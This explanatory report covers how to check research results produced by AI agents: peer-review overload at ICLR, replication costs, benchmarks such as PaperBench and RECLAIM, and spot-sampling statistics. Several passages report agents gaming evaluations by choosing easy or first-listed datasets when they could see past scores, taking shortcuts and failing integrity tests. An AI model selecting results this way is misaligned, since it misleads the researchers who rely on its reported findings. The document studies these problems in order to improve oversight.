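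Mathematicians have objected to the number of papers OpenAI published, since hundreds may attract attention long before anyone can verify them. They also question whether the proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on. The mathematician Melissa Lee, writing in The Conversation, described a senior colleague who looked up the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to assess one of the more prominent results, and its assessment called the result a serious hallucination. Her account appears in 24tv.ua's Russian-language news article *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Someone who knows the field would still have to determine whether the mistake is in the proof or in the model's assessment of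 it.

An unclear proof takes longer to check even if it is correct, so the number of manuscripts understates the work involved. OpenAI set up a procedure for revising and citing the papers and announced support for workshops and conferences where researchers can examine them. This may add some review capacity, but mathematicians still have to decide which of the 372 groups of results to examine first. The company also did not publish the prompts that might have helped them see how the model reached each one.

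### Peer review at machine learning conferences

Academic conferences in machine learning have faced rising numbers of submissions for years, well before AI could write a plausible paper. Reviewers there usually judge a paper from its text, sometimes with the code, and rarely rerun anything. In 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR, had 19,525 submissions, compared with 11,603 the year before. ICLR's fact sheet shows how the supply of reviewers changed over the same year:

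| | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | 68% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | 18% |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | 99% |

The conference roughly doubled its number of area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers and recommend a decision. But it could not recruit reviewers as fast as submissions grew, so submissions per reviewer rose by about 40%.

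Even so, the number of human reviews at the conference kept up with submissions. In a retrospective, its organisers report 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four for each submission and four for each active reviewer (ICLR, 2026).

The organisers were less sure of the reviews' quality. They suspected that some reviewers had a language model do the entire review, but there were too many reviews to rely on people alone to find the bad ones. They ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chairs when both flagged the whole text as AI-written. The area chairs then decided whether the review was poor. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had formed their own judgment and used AI only to write it up.

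Checking references in the submissions also took a lot of human work. Many papers cited publications that did not exist, so an automated system looked for fabricated references by comparing citations with several databases. It produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references first and the programme chairs checked them again by hand, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, subject to appeal. A false alarm rate that seems tolerable for one paper can take up a lot of reviewers' time across almost 20,000 papers.

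### Limits on submissions

For its 2027 conference, ICLR introduced rules to "rate-limit" submissions, as its programme chairs put it. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no author qualified to review under the conference's rules. The chairs argue that a fast-growing field has more newcomers than experts, and that AI has made it easy to generate something that looks like a paper, even for people who cannot verify its claims.

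About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. But many were excellent, so banning them all would have excluded good work. The chairs also concede that the new rule may hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit. It may also encourage qualified reviewers to add their names to papers they did not work on.

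The limits would not have removed much of the 2026 load. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several such papers, and these authors could still have submitted one each. The rules may do more to deter people from using AI to submit dozens of papers in future, but this effect is hard to observe.

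ICLR submissions may have tripled, from 19,525 in 2026 by the conference's own count to 60,000 for 2027. The 60,000 is unofficial and comes from a Mastodon post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026). He attached a screenshot of a post by Denny Zhou claiming that the conference had received more papers than in all previous years combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972, which is too high for 2026 alone but plausible as a running total since 2013. If the 60,000 is accurate and the 2026 ratio of reviewers to submissions still holds, the conference would need about 55,000 active reviewers, compared with 18,054 in 2026.

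Submissions have grown more slowly at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, where they rose by 24% in 2026 to 16,092, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Recruitment might be able to match that pace, since the number of reviewers at ICLR grew by 18% over the same year.

Other responses put more of the work on authors. In September, ICLR (2026) offered them a week of access to a Google tool that looks for errors in a manuscript before submission. Reviewers could not see its comments. In a survey about the tool's trial at another conference, 35% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, reviewers don't have to spend time on errors that authors correct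 before submission.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research set annual quotas for each author in June 2026. The next month it began adding one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound, to the usual human reviews of each submission. In September one of its editors described inviting authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor had picked weak papers, so the finding does not extend to submissions in general. But such conversations could be a quick way to test whether any person understands a paper before a reviewer spends hours on it.

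### A robotic laboratory's new materials

In one case from laboratory science, checking failed even though the volume was small. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, in which software chose recipes, robots carried them out and more software analysed the products. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

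In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. They traced the errors partly to the automated analysis of X-ray patterns, which chemists use to infer how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The predictions had also neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal, so a known, disordered material could be mistaken for a new, ordered one.

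Forty-one products are few enough for people to examine individually, so a shortage of reviewers does not explain the failure well. The specialists found the errors by reanalysing the data, without remaking the materials. This suggests that a team's review capacity depends on its reviewers' expertise as well as their hours. More hours of review by people who trusted the automated X-ray analysis might not have caught the errors.

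### How far the comparison with AI-run experiments holds

In AI-run experiments, as in these cases, producing a claim now takes much less effort than checking it, and one error can spread to other work. OpenAI could trace its sign error to two dependent manuscripts because mathematical papers state which earlier results they use. Research agents that exchange findings as they work may leave a less orderly record, and a team that discovers a flaw would then have to work out which later experiments relied on it.

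Errors in experiments are harder to notice than many errors in software. A faulty code change may crash a product or draw complaints from users. If an agent wrongly concludes that a training method makes a model more honest, the mistake may cause no visible failure, and the claim may stand until somebody tries to replicate it. Flat revert rates would therefore be even less reassuring in a research laboratory than they were in the software company.

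Reviewing an experiment requires the code and logs as well as the paper, whereas a mathematician can in principle find every error in a proof by reading it. A laboratory can require its agents to save everything, but a conference has limited power over what its authors keep.

The laboratory also controls how much work comes in for review. A conference receives work from thousands of strangers, who each gain from a publication while volunteers do the reviewing, and it has to turn people away by rules that seem fair to newcomers. A laboratory pays for both the experiments and the checking, and it can tell its agents to submit fewer results without being unfair to anyone.

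But an organisation may have this control and not use it. The company that He and colleagues studied could have slowed its engineers, but it let human review coverage fall by 21 percentage points. It had a target for the number of merged pull requests but none for review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without a human reviewer. A research laboratory could do the same for its results, but it would first need to know how long a sound check takes.

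## What a check costs compared with the original experiment

How long a sound check takes depends on the result, so it helps to measure a check against the experiment it tests:

cost ratio = cost of the check ÷ cost of the original

If a check costs a tenth as much as the original experiment, a team could check ten results for the price of producing one. The cost includes computing, agent labour (the fees for the language model that writes code and launches jobs) and expert time. Counting these separately is useful because a laboratory can quickly buy more computing and more agents, but an expert takes years to train. A check that costs little money can still use a lot of the expert time that limits review capacity.

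### One run or the whole search

The ratio also depends on whether the original experiment includes the work that led to the final method. An agent rarely reports the first thing it tries, and a method that takes two hours to run may have come from hundreds of hours of work on other methods. Rerunning the method takes as long as the final run but only a small fraction of the time spent on the search.

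The weak-to-strong study published enough figures for a rough estimate. At $22 an agent-hour, Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on the whole search, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. One of the best methods, which scored 0.93, trained the student with 16 different seeds and combined the predictions. The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- An hour of fine-tuning costs $22, the same as an agent-hour. The study gives only a combined figure for computing and model fees. A rerun needs little agent labour, so this may overstate its cost.
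- Each seed takes two hours. The 16-seed method has steps beyond ordinary fine-tuning, so it could take longer.
- The saved code is complete and works at the first attempt.
- An expert costs an employer $125 an hour, or $1,000 for an eight-hour day. This figure is an illustration and does not come from the study.

| Check | Calculation | Cost | Ratio to the final 16-seed run | Ratio to the whole search |
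|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun one seed | 2 hours × $22 | $44 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Rerun all 16 seeds | 32 hours × $22 | $704 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Read for one day | 8 hours × $125 | $1,000 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Repeat the search | 800 agent-hours | $18,000 | 26 | 1 |

The full rerun costs as much as the experiment's final run, but only 4% as much as the search. It would still cost much less than the search even if the assumptions were far off. If each seed took ten hours instead of two, the rerun would cost $3,520, or about 20% of the cost of the search.

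The ratio is this low only because the team checks one winner. The search cost as much as about 25 reruns of this size, so rerunning every method the agents tried would mean paying for much of the search again.

Rerunning the winning method cannot test claims about the search that found it. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and reached a higher final score than nine agents without assigned directions, but they ran only one team of each kind. To find out whether luck explains the difference, someone would have to repeat both searches. Each repeat of the pair would cost about $36,000 if the two teams cost the same.

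The final run can also take most of the computing time. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing neural networks and used around 2,400 GPU-hours (one hour on one graphics processor). The median run took 2.5 hours, so repeating it on a single processor would take about 0.1% of the total. But large validation runs on ImageNet, a standard image collection, used most of the GPU-hours, and repeating them would use just as many again. Researchers tend to save their largest tests for their most promising methods, so the results most worth checking may also require the largest share of the original computing time to check.

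### Expert time

On the assumptions above, a day of expert reading costs the same as 45 agent-hours. That is a small part of an $18,000 budget, but a day on each of the five agents' methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail would cost $5,000. A day on each of the nine agents' logs would cost $9,000, half the cost of the search.

The ratio of checking to original work can be far higher in expert hours than in money. If the two authors who tuned the earlier methods worked full time for all seven days, they did 14 days of work, and a day of checking would have added 7%. An experiment run by an agent takes much less human time. Suppose a researcher supervises an agent for two hours and then spends eight hours reviewing its result. The ratio in expert hours is 4, even if the review costs less than the agent's computing. As agents need less supervision, this ratio rises even if checking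 gets no harder.

In the neural network project, a researcher still spent one to two hours a day watching for failures while the agent was active. If they did this on all 50 working days, supervision took 50 to 100 hours, and an eight-hour day of review would have added only 8% to 16% to that time.

Wen and colleagues do not report how many hours they spent checking. They say it took far less time than it would have taken them to invent the solutions. This is plausible for the methods they describe, because those methods use familiar signals such as a model's confidence and the consistency of its answers. One method simply trains the student on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident, then on all of it. The agents also tested which parts of their methods mattered and dropped most of those that did nothing.

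The remark compares the effort of checking the method with the effort a person would have needed to invent it, most of which agents have removed. It also concerns the solutions, which are easier to check than everything the agents did to reach them. The researchers do not report how long they took to find the agents' shortcuts.

Wen and colleagues also expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for outcomes, because ideas that are hard to verify would eventually emerge. They suggest training agents to make their work legible to people. Their data do not yet show such a trend. The agents' code grew more complex early in the search, then roughly leveled off in complexity while scores continued to rise. But that search lasted only five days and used small models.

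### When a check costs as much as the original, or more

If the original experiment used one seed, checking how much of its score was luck takes more compute than the final run, because the checker has to run several seeds. Five seeds take five times as much compute as one. The uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If scores typically vary by four points from seed to seed, the average of four runs is uncertain by about two points and the average of 16 runs by about one. Checking a claim that one method beats another requires these runs for both methods.

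Some training runs are too large for anyone to repeat as a check, so researchers often test the claim at a smaller scale. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 machine learning papers for agents to reproduce. For each paper, the researchers chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim. They allowed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, which comes to $192 at their price of $2 an hour. Working out the cost of a check also took effort, because only 20 of the papers gave enough detail to take the figure directly, and the researchers had to estimate it for the other 80.

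A smaller experiment tests a narrower claim, because its result may not hold at full size. Wen and colleagues warn that methods discovered on small models may not work on large ones, and that methods that fail on small models may work on large ones. For example, approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might succeed on more capable ones. Outsiders cannot repeat the full-size test if it needs a company's private training system, as the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did.

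Reimplementation also takes a lot of work because someone working from a paper has to rediscover many details that the original team knew but left out. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) measured how the difficulty grows as more code is removed. The study took the code of four papers that other people had already replicated, deleted some of the important functions and asked agents to restore them and obtain the original results. With one function missing, the best agent succeeded 36.5% of the time. With two missing, the best rate was 9.6%, and with five missing, most agents almost never succeeded. These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempt had a 30-minute limit. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring, because agents had to match more results when more functions were deleted.

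### Measured costs of reruns and replications

Rerunning a paper's released code is now cheap. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports an average cost of $1.67 per reproducibility assessment of a social science paper, most of it for executing the code. Agents also do this well enough that *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats accuracy on CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, as saturated. The hardest version of the benchmark gives agents only the code, the data and a short explanatory file.

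Agents can also test whether a finding survives other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) did this for ten published papers, for a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. The most expensive cost $96. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a more elaborate system, which ran about 88 agents on a typical paper and took 22 hours from start to finish. Both projects worked with existing data. In machine learning, a similar reanalysis often means retraining the model for every alternative, which could cost far more.

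*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests how well AI agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference from scratch, without seeing the original code. People who had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one also attempted three of the papers. Their best attempts out of three met 41.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 model met 26.6% on the same papers.

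At $125 an hour, 48 hours of work costs $6,000 and yields less than half of a replication. Starace and colleagues found that grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours, while their AI judge cost about $66. Writing the grading criteria for each paper took several weeks, with help from one of the paper's authors. Deciding whether a replication had succeeded was therefore a large part of its cost.

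By 2026, an agent's attempt cost less than half an hour of expert time at that rate. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average costs of $4.90 to $54.90 per PaperBench paper, depending on the system, with one graphics processor for up to 24 hours. Evaluating all 20 papers under its grading setup cost about $832, or $42 per paper.

The price of an attempt matters less if most attempts fail. In *RECLAIM*, which used papers from 2025, the success rate depended heavily on what the original authors had released:

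| Released by the authors | Work left for the agent | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model and run the experiment | 33 | 27% |
| Data but no code | Write the code, then do the rest | 33 | 15% |

More computing would probably not have helped much. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped early. On the papers with the largest allowances, agents used only 6.2% of the computing available and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper. They did not test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger agents may do better.

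*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports far greater success than Salunkhe and colleagues did. Its agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without the authors' code, completed all 12 attempts on four papers. The papers may have been easier, since two of them needed only a laptop. The studies also defined success differently. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one number per paper in advance and used a separate model to trace how the agent had obtained it. *Coding-agents* counted an attempt as complete when it passed the project's own checks on a list of targets, and that list varied from run to run.

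Failed attempts are expensive because somebody has to find out whether the paper or the agent was at fault. Suppose agents attempt 100 papers without code at $50 each, and 15 attempts succeed. The agents cost $5,000. If an expert spends half a day, or $500, on each of the 85 failures, the experts cost $42,500, about 90% of the total. Many of the failures would be false alarms if the papers were sound. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code. Those were different papers, but the figure suggests that a 15% success rate reflects the limits of the agents more than the quality of the research.

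A team that checks its own agents' work can avoid some of this effort. It can require the agents to save their code, data and trained models, so that a checker never has to start from a description alone. It can also specify one number to check for each claim, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. One number is quicker to judge than the hundreds of requirements for a typical PaperBench paper.

### What the more expensive checks catch

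Spending more on a check makes sense only if it finds more. For Luo and colleagues' auditing model, the benefit of seeing the code and logs depended on the kind of flaw:

| Flaw | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
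| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Results selected by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The improvement was greatest for leaked test data, which is seldom visible in a paper but can be seen directly in the code. Choices that are stated in the paper can also be hard to judge without the logs. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory a list of 20 test datasets in random order, and it picked the first four in 82% of the runs where it chose from the list. A paper that lists only those four looks normal to a reader who hasn't seen the other 16. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not.

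Access to the logs and code also saves work later. Suppose that 10 of 100 results are flawed. At the detection and false-alarm rates averaged across the four flaws, an auditor with only the papers would find about five of the flawed results and wrongly flag 40 sound ones. With the logs and code, the auditor would find about eight and wrongly flag 27. An expert who follows up every flag would therefore check about nine results for each real flaw when the auditor has only the papers, and four or five when it also has the logs and code. Both figures could differ for a stronger auditing model or a human reader.

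Some flaws do not appear in the code. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and asked an author of each submission to review the result. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable because the data have changed. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and additional computing.

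Rerunning the agents' experiments would have revealed few problems. The agents wrote a script to reproduce all their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more convincing. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Their objections concerned what the experiments could establish. In the study of unreliable predictions, the agent tried several warning signals, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personality study, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting typical words, so the measure could rise without any deeper change in the model's personality. Rerunning the experiments with new seeds would have confirmed the numbers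 in both studies without fixing either problem.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the same questions. Two papers are also a small sample. But the reviewers gave specific reasons, and the researchers published the reviews so that others can judge them. In a repeat of the tabular data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

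Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes "days on the review" but do not give the hours each reviewer spent. Two days of an expert's time would cost about $2,000. Each of the two main runs used less than half of its $3,000 for model fees. If each also used 300 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, it cost at most $2,100 in total. The review would then cost nearly as much as the original run, or more, although the expert ran no experiments.

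An outsider would probably have needed longer. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the reviewer of the tabular data paper already knew from experience that the agent's signals did not work. A conference reviewer with a few hours and less specialised knowledge is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues chose the slower kind of review, and they studied only two papers partly because it takes so much of experts' time.

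## How many results to spot-check

A careful review can take nearly as much work as the experiment, so a team whose agents finish hundreds of results a week may have time to check only some of them. In a spot check, reviewers examine a sample to judge the whole batch. How much the team learns depends on how it picks the sample and whether reviewers notice the flaws in it. In the simplest case, the team picks at random and its reviewers miss nothing.

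### The chance of finding a flaw

The flaw rate *f* is the share of results in the batch that are wrong in a way that matters. A randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* results are all sound is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives:

chance of at least one flawed result in the sample = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a flaw rate of 5%, a sample of ten has a 40% chance of including a flawed result. To find the sample size for a 95% chance, set (1 − *f*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solve for *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). Rounded up, the answers are:

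| Flaw rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of including a flaw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Halving the flaw rate roughly doubles the number of checks needed. The five reviewers in the earlier example, who can together do 50 checks a week, would need just over a week for 59 checks and six weeks for 299.

A team that finds no flaws in its sample can use the same formula to estimate the highest flaw rate still compatible with that result. At 95% confidence, this limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* for small flaw rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers check 50 results in a week and all are sound, the flaw rate could still be as high as 6%. At any higher rate, a sample of 50 would be clean less than 5% of the time. After six clean weeks, the limit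 falls to 1%, provided that the agents did the same kind of work with the same model throughout.

Measuring a flaw rate takes more checks than detecting that flaws exist. Suppose reviewers find three flawed results in a sample of 299. Their best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of flaw rates reasonably compatible with the sample) runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. They would need about 1,500 checks to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point.

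### Number and fraction

The formula treats the batch as endless. In a real batch, each sound result that a reviewer removes leaves the flawed ones slightly more concentrated among the rest, so a small batch needs fewer checks. At a flaw rate of 1%, the exact numbers for a 95% chance are:

| Results in the batch | Flawed results | Checks needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 155 | 78% |
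| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |

Between the last two rows, the batch grows tenfold but the sample grows by only four checks. A rule such as "check 1% of everything" therefore protects large batches much better than small ones. In a batch of 1,000, it means ten checks and about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten flawed results, while in a batch of 100,000 with the same share of flawed results, it means 1,000 checks, which are nearly certain to find at least one.

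A small random sample is useful to a small team of reviewers only if they want to know about the batch as a whole. If 1% of 100,000 results are flawed, a sample of 299 would include about three of the 1,000 flawed results, leaving about 997 uncorrected. Any particular flawed result has about a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, and the team would have to check 95% of the batch to raise that chance to 95%. If a decision depends on one result, somebody should check that result rather than rely on random sampling to include it.

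### Reviewers who miss flaws

Real reviewers overlook things. If their detection rate is *d*, a random check finds a flaw with probability *f* × *d*, and this product takes the place of *f* in the formula:

chance of finding at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

At a flaw rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw, so a team needs 598 checks rather than 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stopping at 299 would lower that chance to 78%. The rule of three becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*), where *n* is the number of results checked and *d* is the detection rate, so a clean sample of 50 would be compatible with a flaw rate as high as 12%.

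Quick checks can catch more flaws than careful ones in the same amount of time. Suppose a two-hour check catches 80% of flaws and a half-hour check catches 40%. In 100 hours, reviewers can do 50 careful checks or 200 quick ones. If 5% of results are flawed, the careful checks will catch two flaws on average and the quick checks four.

But the arithmetic assumes that reviewers miss flaws at random. Suppose instead that half the flaws are obvious in the write-up and the other half are visible only in the logs, which nobody opens. The average detection rate is still 50%, and 598 checks are still likely to find a flaw, but no number of checks will find one that is visible only in the logs. An average detection rate is useful only if reviewers have some chance of catching each kind of flaw that matters.

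Two reviewers can estimate their detection rates by checking the same sample separately. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds ten, with six in common. The first caught six of the second's ten, or 60%. If those 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the sample has about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about four remain undetected. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as two people with the same training might.

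If reviewers also wrongly object to 5% of sound results, 299 checks at a flaw rate of 1% will produce about 15 false alarms and three real flaws. The team can't treat these objections as evidence about the batch until someone has investigated all 18.

### Flaws with a common cause

Flaws in research are often related. Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician quoted by Retraction Watch, was not surprised that OpenAI's sign error had spread to three manuscripts. When agents run experiments, a bug in a shared data loader or scoring script could spoil every result that depends on it.

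Suppose 10,000 results come from 100 codebases, 100 from each, and a bug in one codebase has ruined all of its results, so the flaw rate is 1%. If reviewers check 294 results chosen at random from the whole batch, they have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If they save effort by reviewing three randomly chosen codebases in full, they check 300 results but have only a 3% chance of including a bad one. If they check one result from each codebase, they are certain to include a bad one within 100 checks, whereas a random sample of 100 from the whole batch would have about a 64% chance.

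The advantage of sampling by codebase depends on how many of a codebase's results the bug affects. If it spoils only 20 of the 100, one check of that codebase has a one in five chance of hitting a bad result. The reviewers would then need 13 checks in each codebase, or 1,300 in all, for a 95% chance of finding the bug. A random sample of the whole batch would need only slightly more, at 1,390. Sampling by codebase works best for errors in code that every experiment runs, such as data loading and scoring. Finding one bad result can also lead the team to all the others that the same bug affected.

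Clusters also make an estimated flaw rate less precise, because ten results from one codebase may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of results checked in each codebase, and the correlation *r* measures how alike results from the same codebase are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different codebases, and 1 if each codebase's results are either all sound or all flawed. With 300 checks spread evenly over ten codebases and an *r* of 0.2, the effective sample size is 44. It would be 300 if each check came from a different codebase.

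### Sampling by agent

Taking a set number of results from every group is a form of stratified sampling, and it works for agents as well as codebases. It is most useful when the groups differ a lot. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, 21 of the 135 papers (16%) passed every integrity test. That average describes none of the agents well, because GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

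A random sample of 15 papers from this pool would include, on average, fewer than two by GPT-6 Astra, so a reviewer could easily miss that its work was much better. Fifteen papers from each agent are enough to show that difference, but not to measure it well. If 11 of an agent's 15 papers pass, the 95% interval for its pass rate is 45% to 92%. An agent with no passes in 15 attempts could still have a true pass rate of 18%.

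A team that samples by group has to weight each group by its share of the results when it calculates an overall flaw rate. Suppose one agent produces 90% of the results and another 10%, and reviewers check 50 from each. They find one flaw in the first agent's work (2%) and 15 in the second's (30%). Pooling the 100 checks would give a flaw rate of 16%. The correct estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%.

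### Acceptance sampling

Factories had to judge large batches from small samples long before research laboratories did. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a systematic approach in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Inspectors take a random sample from a batch and count the defective items. The batch passes if the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number. Otherwise, inspectors check the whole batch and replace every defective item they find.

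Any such plan can go wrong in two ways. A bad batch may pass because the sample happened to look good (the consumer's risk), or a good batch may fail because the sample happened to look bad (the producer's risk). Two plans that give the same protection against a flaw rate of 5% can differ greatly in how they treat better work:

| Plan | Chance of passing at a 1% flaw rate | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
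| Check 59, accept only if all are sound | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| Check 181, accept up to four flawed | 96% | 70% | 5% |

The smaller sample requires fewer initial checks, but it sends almost half of the batches with a 1% flaw rate to full inspection. Dodge and Romig therefore chose the plan that minimised total inspection, including inspection of failed batches, at a factory's usual flaw rate.

They also calculated the worst average quality that could leave the factory. Very good batches pass but contain few defects, while very bad ones almost always fail, and inspectors then remove the defects. The most defects therefore get through at a defect rate in between. Under the 59-check plan, that rate is about 1.7%, and on average about 0.6% of the items passed on are defective.

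Applying the guarantee to research would take a lot of reviewer time. At a flaw rate of 1.7%, 63% of batches would fail, and for each failed batch of 1,000 results, the five reviewers would need almost 19 weeks to check the rest. A laboratory could avoid this work by sending failed batches back to the agents or not using them, but the guarantee would then depend on whether the agents fixed the flaws and whether anyone had already built on the results.

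### Raising the sampling rate after a failure

Inspectors can also adjust how much they check as evidence comes in. Under MIL-STD-105, a standard for goods bought by the US military, they switched to a stricter plan when two out of five consecutive batches failed and switched back after five in a row passed. Mo recommends a similar approach for research agents, with lighter oversight for agents that people have already checked extensively in a field and heavier oversight for new uses. Mo's middle tier of review combines random samples with items flagged by an automatic check. A team that does this should record the two separately, because flagged items are more likely to be flawed and would inflate the estimated rate of flawed results.

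In 1943, Dodge published an inspection plan for continuous production that suits agents that deliver results one at a time. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have no defects, then checks only a random fraction. When the inspector finds a defect, he or she goes back to checking every item.

Suppose reviewers check every result until 50 in a row are sound, then check one in ten. If 1% of results are flawed, full checking lasts 65 results on average and the lighter checking that follows lasts 1,000, so reviewers check about 16% of the output. If 10% are flawed, a run of 50 sound results is rare. Full checking then lasts about 1,930 results on average and lighter checking only 100, so reviewers check 96%.

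The plan increases checking when quality declines, without anyone having to measure the decline. But with 200 results a week, the workload would rise from 31 checks to 191, and the five reviewers can do only 50, so they would fall behind just when the work was worst. The plan therefore needs a way to stop or slow the agents while full checking lasts. It also depends on how many flaws the reviewers catch. If they caught only half, a flaw rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would check 59% of the results instead of 96%.

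### The Kosmos assessment

One of the few published spot checks of AI research concerns Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature before writing its reports. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, far more than a person could review in the same time.

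In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis to check statements about the data and their own search to check statements about the literature. For statements that interpreted or combined findings, they judged whether the inference was reasonable.

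The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The percentages for each type match the counts below, which also allow a calculation of 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 73% to 94% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 63% to 94% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 33% to 80% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 70% to 87% |

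The figure for synthesis is the least certain. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the experts would have needed to check about 94 synthesis statements instead of 19. Even so, the sample suggests that Kosmos is worse at drawing conclusions than at analysing data. If it were equally accurate at both, a difference this large would arise only about 2% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

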